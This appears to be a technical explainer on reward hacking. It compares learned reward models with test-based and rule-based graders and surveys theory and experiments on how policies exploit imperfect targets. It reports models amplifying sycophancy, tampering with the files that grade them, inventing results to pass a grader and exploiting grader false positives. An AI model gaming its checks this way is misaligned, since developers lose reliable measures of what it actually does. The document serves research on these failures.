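# Alternatives to learned reward models as training targets, and how to test whether they can be gamed

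## Learned reward models and why developers look for substitutes

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant. This requires a training target, which is a quantity that training raises, such as a score, a likelihood or a pass rate. For most requests, nobody can write a program that computes how good an answer is. Developers therefore usually ask people which of several answers they prefer and train a second model, called a learned reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt.

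Learned reward models were a substitute for cruder training targets. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The older targets for this task were imitation of human-written summaries and ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference text. Imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, human-judged quality peaked sooner as the number of candidates grew, and at a much lower level, than when a reward model chose the summary.

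### From comparisons to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for later systems. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking yielded a set of pairwise comparisons.

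The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting then means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a is the response that the person chose, the loss to minimise is

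loss = − average over comparisons of log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Only differences enter this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the model it started from, training maximises

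average of r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, take the responses that the trained policy writes, ask how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. At 4 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, a typical response has become about 55 times likelier than it was. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model learned. The size of β sets the balance, with a small β allowing more optimisation pressure. (Several papers write β for the inverse of this coefficient,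 which reverses the reading.)

PPO needs an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and a grader scores each one. The grader can be a program, a learned reward model or a prompted language model. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the grader marks eight responses pass or fail. If two pass, each of them gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This matters for gaming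 because, if the only pass on a hard prompt is a false positive (a response that the grader accepts although it fails the intended goal), it gets the largest advantage a passing response can get.

### What the score measures, and where it errs

A reward model's score predicts the approval of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they did not claim to capture human values in general. Those labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 70%. The developers instructed labellers to prioritise helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because they cared most about those. Even if a reward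 model had predicted the training labels perfectly, its score would have been a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants.

Actual predictors add errors of their own. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. Length is the best-known source of error. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five preferred a flat assertion to a hedged one, even when the flat assertion was false. Adding a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt led the models to favour the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right, depending on the model. The paper also found smaller effects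 from the order of answer options and from how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

Even a small error of this kind can matter, because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens for sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief. Light optimisation makes agreement with a mistaken user more common if, among the starting policy's responses, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that agree at the outset, so the shift is small when the policy almost never agrees. The bias in the reward comes from the labels, when the people who supply them favour agreement. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example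 from April 2025, when an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o warmly affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

Developers can keep the reward model and correct its known errors one at a time, but correcting one bias can introduce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. Responses got shorter, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, with four random seeds per setting. The paper also reviews 30 published works on correcting biases of this sort, none of which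 reported enough to show whether the bias had been removed or replaced by another.

### Reward hacking

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Machine learning researchers usually call it reward hacking, or gaming the target, when the training score rises while performance on the intended goal stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It also proved that proxies immune to reward hacking are rare, a theorem the next section discusses. Under a stricter definition from Laidlaw and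 colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable only if optimising it leaves the true reward below that of the starting policy. None of these definitions mentions intent, so a policy can game its target by stumbling on responses that score well. Acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards is a separate behaviour, called reward-seeking.

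Reward hacking is easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, under the same measure. A policy that games a reward model, as Lambert points out, has become better at earning the score, and it will earn high scores on new prompts too. The problem is that the score is a flawed measure of the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, noted that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, with performance on a finite sample as the proxy. Still, scoring held-out prompts with the same grader will expose overfitting but can miss reward hacking completely. Detecting reward hacking takes a reference measure, which is an independent and better measure of the goal that is not used in training.

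### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Human judgement is the natural reference measure, but it is expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by simulating human judgement. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. When they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

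The clearest results came from best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence of this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

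If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 147 responses. At d = 4, the gold score is back to zero, the level of the starting policy.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
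| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, sixteen samples secure 90% of the available gain, so stopping early sacrifices little. The table also shows how people using different definitions can disagree about whether a run was hacked. Between d = 2 and d = 4, the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, which is reward hacking on the ordinary definition, but the policy is still better than the one it started from. On Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, hacking begins only past d = 4, where the policy becomes worse than the starting one.

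Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), with its own constants. It also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in score, so a KL figure that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data both raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

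Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to what David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses outside the range on which the reward model learned, where the old relation between features and quality no longer holds. For example, added length may improve ordinary answers but make extremely long ones worse. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would shrink the gains in the gold score without making it fall. If the noise and the gold score had equal variances, half of each apparent gain would be real. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an adversarial form, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that and cautioned that their curves might break down for models capable of it. Models are much stronger now, so the curves are best read as a record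 of what happens without deliberate manipulation.

A second limitation of the simulation is that a gold reward model is not a person. Lambert complained in *Specifying objectives in RLHF* (Interconnects, 2023) that public research on the subject relied on simulated reward models. There is some human evidence, and it is consistent with the simulation. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to judge summaries from policies optimised to varying degrees against one reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

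*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional human data would help. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number multiplies the gain by only about 1.41. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but either curve implies steeply diminishing returns from buying more labels. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

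### Two families of substitute

Because patches to a learned reward model can shift the problem and more data helps only slowly, some developers have dropped the model wherever they could. The most influential case is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards, such as comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known result or running code against test cases, and calls the approach "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained that its developers had kept neural reward models out of reasoning training because they had seen reward hacking of these models in large runs. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the last stage of R1's training brought back learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, where no rule was available.

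Structural criteria are checkable properties of an output or of its relation to other outputs. Examples are answer checks, test suites, agreement among several samples from the same model, and a written list of requirements if a grader can mark each one as met or not met. With generative criteria, developers train the policy to reproduce or predict text from a source such as demonstrations, reference answers, a stronger teacher model or a collection of documents. Direct training on preferences falls between the two families because it discards the separate reward model but keeps the human comparisons and any biases in them.

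Each of these replaces predicted approval with another proxy, and choosing among them raises three questions. The first is what the new target measures. A test suite measures whether code passes those tests, and a likelihood measures resemblance to a source. The second is which bad responses the target accepts and which good ones it rejects. The third is whether training will steer the policy towards those errors. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples cannot answer the third question, because optimisation changes which responses are graded. Lamparth and colleagues proved this for corrections to reward models. The answer depends on how often the starting policy already produces the misjudged responses, how much higher they score than honest ones, and how strongly the developer intends to optimise.

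## What can be guaranteed when an imperfect target is optimised

A developer who adopts a substitute target would like a guarantee that raising it can never make the model worse at the real task. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such a guarantee exists. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

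J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair over a set of policies if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ in the set raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no two policies like this, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a higher count never goes with fewer clean rooms overall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. In this example, leaving rooms out is harmless as long as they are worth no more in total than any single room the proxy counts.

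### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot chooses a fixed set of rooms, whereas a language model spreads probability over many responses. This difference leaves almost no unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can assign any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

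This is because average reward is linear in the probabilities. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses: a correct one, a false positive and one that the grader rejects. Their proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If a policy moves one percentage point of probability from the correct response and two from the rejected one to the false positive, its average proxy reward rises by 0.02 and its average true reward falls by 0.01. Whenever two linear functions rank policies differently, some small shift like this raises one and lowers the other. The result therefore still holds under some natural restrictions, such as considering only policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic.

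Restricting the policies to a finite list helps. If the policy must pick one of the three responses with certainty, the same proxy becomes unhackable, because whenever the proxy and the true reward compare two responses differently, one of them scores the two equally. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They did not show that a developer's own proxy will be one of these. With three prompts instead of one, the proxy in the example is hackable again even without randomness. A policy that answers one prompt correctly and fails the others scores 1 on both measures, while a policy with two false positives and a failure scores 2 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward.

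The shortest useful list of policies contains only the starting policy and the optimised one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this two-policy case, which matches Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition of hacking. A developer can check for this kind of hacking with a reference measure, but only after training.

Skalse and colleagues stressed that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it orders any pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never reach those policies. They concluded that developers must prevent hacking by limiting the available policies or the optimisation, or else use methods that do not optimise a reward. Predicting what will happen in a given run requires a theory of which policies training will reach.

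### The policy that a KL penalty selects

The usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, has an exact solution. For one prompt, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 and maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot change the total to first order, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same constant for every response:

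r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − β = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose the starting policy gives a correct response 20% of the time, a false positive 5% of the time and a rejected response 75% of the time. Accepted responses get a reward of 1 and rejected responses get 0. With β at 0.5, the probabilities of the two accepted types are multiplied by exp(2), about 7.39, and the probability of a rejected response is multiplied by 1. The products are 1.48, 0.37 and 0.75, and dividing them by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29.

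| β | Correct | False positive | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 20% |

The grader gives the same reward to correct responses and false positives, so the share of accepted responses that are wrong stays constant. At β = 0.5, false positives still nearly triple as a share of all output, from 5% to 14%, but correct responses increase in the same proportion. If a pass/fail grader accepts every correct response, this solution cannot reduce accuracy.

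Graded scores don't provide this protection. If a wrong response scores 1 and a correct one scores 0.8, the odds in favour of the wrong one are multiplied by exp(0.2/β), which is 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.1.

Even in the pass/fail case, pooling responses across prompts can make hacking appear to grow. For example, a grader might accept 90% of responses to an easy prompt, 5% of which are wrong, and 10% of responses to a hard prompt, half of which are wrong. Pooled over both prompts, 9.5% of accepted responses are wrong. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both prompts without changing the share of accepted responses that are wrong on either one, the pooled figure rises to 27.5%. Comparisons should therefore calculate this share for each prompt, then average across prompts.

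### Inheritance or amplification

According to the exact solution, a trained policy's hacks all come from the starting model, and their ratio to correct answers stays the same. Actual training takes a limited number of gradient steps, often with no KL penalty, and studies of it have reached conflicting results. Most of these studies cover reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which means training on automatic checks such as tests and known answers.

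The studies disagree partly because they examined different kinds of error. Suppose a grader accepts correct responses with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.2, and its mistakes are otherwise random. A correct response then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, regardless of its other features. This is the true reward on a compressed scale, so it ranks policies correctly and no policy can exploit it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this into a theory of training with noisy rewards, in which noise changes how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns, as long as correct responses pass more often than wrong ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report experiments that fit the theory. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems and drew fresh reward errors throughout training. With error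 rates up to 20%, the final validation reward stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors in a preregistered experiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter coding model was trained with GRPO on 250 problems and rewarded either by the original tests, about three per problem, or by a separate set of about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model trained on the stronger tests did only 0.2 points better on held-out problems, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded responses both early and late in the 400-step main runs, and a continuation to 800 steps found no growth either. The untrained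 models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. These results support the view that trained models inherit such errors from the untrained ones, but only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The evidence for amplification comes from errors that a policy can trigger at will. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic and added faults to a perfect grader. Random errors, and systematic rejection of correct answers in a certain format, only delayed learning. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, the models soon earned full reward on nearly every attempt and stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing a particular word, the result depended on the word. One word left the reasoning mostly intact, and accuracy levelled off. Another was associated with answers in which the model made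 up its results, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Accuracy could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first, and in one comparison the grader with the lower error rate did more damage. Neither the average error rate nor the selection error (the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two responses) can predict these outcomes by itself.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle that they could pass either by solving it or by tampering with the files that define and check it. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to tamper during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained tampering. After further reinforcement learning, some of these models tampered in more than 96% of their final responses, although one 8-billion-parameter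 Llama model still almost never did. Some models abandoned correct solutions they had found earlier. Because the KL-regularised solution for a pass/fail grader never reduces accuracy, inheritance alone cannot explain this result or the collapse in the arithmetic experiment.

### When prompts share the same mistake

A possible explanation is that the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a transformer policy of about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to compute the probability of every response exactly. The task was to multiply two digits between 2 and 9, which gives 64 prompts, and the possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings.

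For each prompt, the grader accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64. The number of mistakes in the grader stayed fixed, so an audit that counted errors would have given every version the same score. They measured the hack fraction, which is the share of the probability on accepted answers that falls on the wrong one, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 in the starting model.

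After training, a policy with shared parameters had a hack fraction of 0.025 when each wrong answer passed on a single prompt, and 0.160 when the same wrong answer passed on all 64. Its true accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. As a control, the researchers gave every prompt its own copy of the transformer and trained each copy on that prompt alone. The number of prompts sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 prompts, the separate copies reached 96% accuracy and their hack fraction fell.

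Because training compares each response with the average reward on its prompt, a wrong answer gets a push upwards on each prompt that accepts it and a push downwards on each prompt that rejects it, in proportion to how often the model gives it there. Shared parameters carry these pushes from prompt to prompt. To a first approximation, the effect of a wrong answer's own pushes is proportional to

u − V

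where V is the policy's current pass rate and u is the share of the model's tendency to give that answer that falls on prompts accepting it. (The exact u also weights each prompt by how strongly an update there affects the others.) If 40% of that tendency falls on accepting prompts and the pass rate is 60%, the net push is downwards. Because V rises during training, a wrong answer can gain ground early and lose it later. The formula describes only part of the interaction between prompts, and Li and colleagues found the remainder to be about as large.

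The 0.160 figure does not establish amplification by itself. The ten runs behind it ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, which is below the starting value. The direction of change also depended on the learning rate, as the average changes in hack fraction under the Adam optimiser show:

| Learning rate | Wrong answer passes on 1 prompt | Same wrong answer passes on all 64 |
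|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The headline results use the smallest learning rate whose grader score was within 0.001 of the best. That rate was usually 0.001, and it could be chosen without access to the truth. At a learning rate of 0.003, all ten runs amplified the universal wrong answer. In every row, sharing a mistake across more prompts made the outcome worse, but whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate. GRPO with sampled responses showed the same pattern, with a change of −0.103 at one end and +0.663 at the other.

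A KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting mix, as the exact solution predicts. This lowered accuracy where training would otherwise have removed the wrong answers. When each wrong answer passed on one prompt, raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways to repair a grader that accepted two wrong answers on every prompt, one universal and one specific to that prompt. One repair removed the universal answer and the other removed all the prompt-specific ones, so each eliminated 64 mistakes. At the selected learning rate, removing the universal answer led to 99% accuracy and removing the others led to 91%, a gap of 8 points. At the higher rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 points, with a confidence interval from 22 to 55. The grader's own score stayed above 97% in all these runs, so the training curve would not have shown which repair was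 better. Sharing parameters across prompts widened the gap mainly at the higher rate, since a policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of 6 points.

The experiment may explain why the earlier studies disagree. The false positives in Zhang's test suites were specific to individual problems, whereas tampering with a checker or using a magic word works on every problem. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured u in those larger settings. It also fits Zhang's results imperfectly, since problem-specific errors there held steady rather than declining. The toy model learned its wrong answers from contaminated training data, and a shared mistake in it is one identical string. In a large language model, a shared mistake would more likely be the same kind of error.

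### When correctness falls as the score rises

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived conditions for hacking to grow that do not depend on a particular task. They studied gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise, and assumed a grader that accepts every correct response. Let p be the probability that the grader accepts a response and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is then p(1 − q), and it falls while the score rises whenever

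p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

The right side is the gain in correctness from the grader accepting more responses, and the left side is the loss from a larger share of accepted responses being wrong. If the grader accepts half of all responses and a fifth of those are wrong, a one-point rise in p lowers correctness only if q also rises by more than about 1.6 points.

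A further condition determines when q grows at all. For each group of responses (correct, wrongly accepted and rejected), let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. The wrong share grows exactly when

(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q · ‖s_wrong − s_correct‖² > 0

The term with q in front, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. It arises because false positives contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so hacking tends to reinforce itself. The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct responses. If it is negative enough, it outweighs the hack bias and the wrong share shrinks.

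Their language model experiment produced an extreme case. The task was to rewrite a string of digits, but the grader checked only the last two, and each prompt included a hint containing a wrong answer that would pass. The researchers first fine-tuned a small Qwen2 model on data in which 30% of the examples were false positives. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. The result shows that this failure is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because so much of the fine-tuning data was contaminated and every prompt supplied a wrong answer.

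The paper also proves that training data alone cannot rule out such a failure. Suppose two worlds have the same grader, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same rewards in both, so the complete record of prompts, responses, scores and gradients has the same distribution. No monitor that relies on this record alone can tell the worlds apart, and no controller that relies on it alone can guarantee fewer false positives without risking correct responses. The proof does not apply to a person or a second model that knows something about the task, because they bring in outside information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues added such information by labelling a random quarter of accepted responses as right or wrong. Using these labels to correct the gradient raised correctness to 95%.

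### Limiting the optimisation pressure

Early stopping is the simplest limit. In Moya and colleagues' simulations with a simple policy, its effect depended on how many accepted responses were wrong at the outset. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Stopping early would have lost some improvement in the first case and helped in the second, but in the third correctness would already have fallen. The grader's score rose in all three, so choosing when to stop requires a reference measure.

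Quantilisation limits optimisation pressure and comes with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person would probably do, ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples at random from what remains. (This q is unrelated to the wrong share above.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm is at most 1/q times its original value.

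Suppose a trusted model gives a disastrous response once in 1,000 attempts. Sampling from the 10% of its responses that the proxy ranks highest (quantilisation) raises this to at most one in 100, even if the proxy ranks every disaster at the top. Sampling from the top 1% raises it to at most one in 10, and for the top 0.1% the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, because a response can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, which makes it at most n times as likely. Quantilisation scores highest on the proxy among strategies with the same bound on expected harm.

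The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution, and it weakens with repetition. Two successive choices from the top 10% can make a bad sequence 100 times as likely as it is under that distribution. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* identifies another assumption in the original setting, that whatever the proxy leaves out can only do harm. The post defends a version of this assumption, arguing that people may forget to penalise some failures but are unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

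A KL penalty gives comparable protection if scores are bounded. If they lie between 0 and 1, the exact solution makes no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before, or 7.4 times at β = 0.5. No such bound applies when scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can then fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

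The failure arises because a policy can produce enormous errors very rarely. Suppose that errors above t have probability 1/t² under the starting policy, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. A new policy could produce them once in 100 responses. Its average score would rise by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy would be below 0.1 nats. If it instead produced errors above a million once in 100,000 responses, the gain would be at least as large and the divergence would be under 0.0002 nats. The score can therefore grow without limit while the true quality of the output does not change. If the errors are light-tailed, with probability exp(−t) of exceeding t, producing errors above 1,000 once in 100 responses requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

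Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the optimal policy grow without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring text but found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only 0.03. However, they doubted that real errors are independent of quality. The heavy-tailed failure cannot occur when scores are bounded, which rules it out for pass/fail tests, but these tests are still vulnerable to the growth in false positives that Moya and colleagues observed.

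## Using tests, answer checks and proofs as the target

When a program can recognise a good response, developers can train on that program's output instead of using a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is based on this idea. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of how such graders err, reports that RLVR is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

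### One training step

Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with an instruction to put the final answer in a box. Suppose the policy writes eight responses. The grader finds the boxed number in each one, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the stored answer, 79.637. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. GRPO then turns the eight scores into advantages and uses them to update the policy.

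A coding task works the same way. The prompt might ask for a function that returns the nth term of an arithmetic progression, given the first term and the step. The grader runs each of the eight programs on stored inputs. For example, with a first term of 1 and a step of 2, the fifth term should be 9. A program scores 1 if it returns the right result on every test, and 0 if it gets one wrong, crashes or runs out of time.

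In both tasks, the score depends on only part of the response, but the update reinforces all of it. For example, if the boxed number is right, training also reinforces the reasoning above it, which the grader didn't check.

Formal proofs allow a stricter check. The policy writes a proof of a given statement in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows.

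### The case for programs as graders

A program takes little compute to run and needs no human labels. It gives the same response the same score every time, so a developer can replay a suspicious result and trace it to a line of code. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found an answer checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A developer can fix that fault in minutes but would struggle even to find a comparable one in a neural network's weights.

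Unlike a language model acting as a grader, a program that compares numbers is also unaffected by tone, confidence and length. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, single symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers about 81% of the time on average.

Rule-based checkers have worked well in mathematics, where at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. Their usual mistake is to reject right answers, which Egashira and colleagues found mostly slows learning. Even a check that models can easily tamper with can be good enough. When Khalifa and colleagues let models edit the tests that graded them, most off-the-shelf models simply got better at the puzzle.

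It is nearly true that no policy can fool a compiler or a program that checks proofs, but what these programs check can differ from what the developer wants. Srivastava and Aggarwal overlooked this gap when they argued, in an earlier survey cited by Gupta and Joshi, that RLVR all but ends reward hacking because such checkers can't be fooled. Even a deterministic score can mislead. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about RLVR, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

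### What each check leaves out

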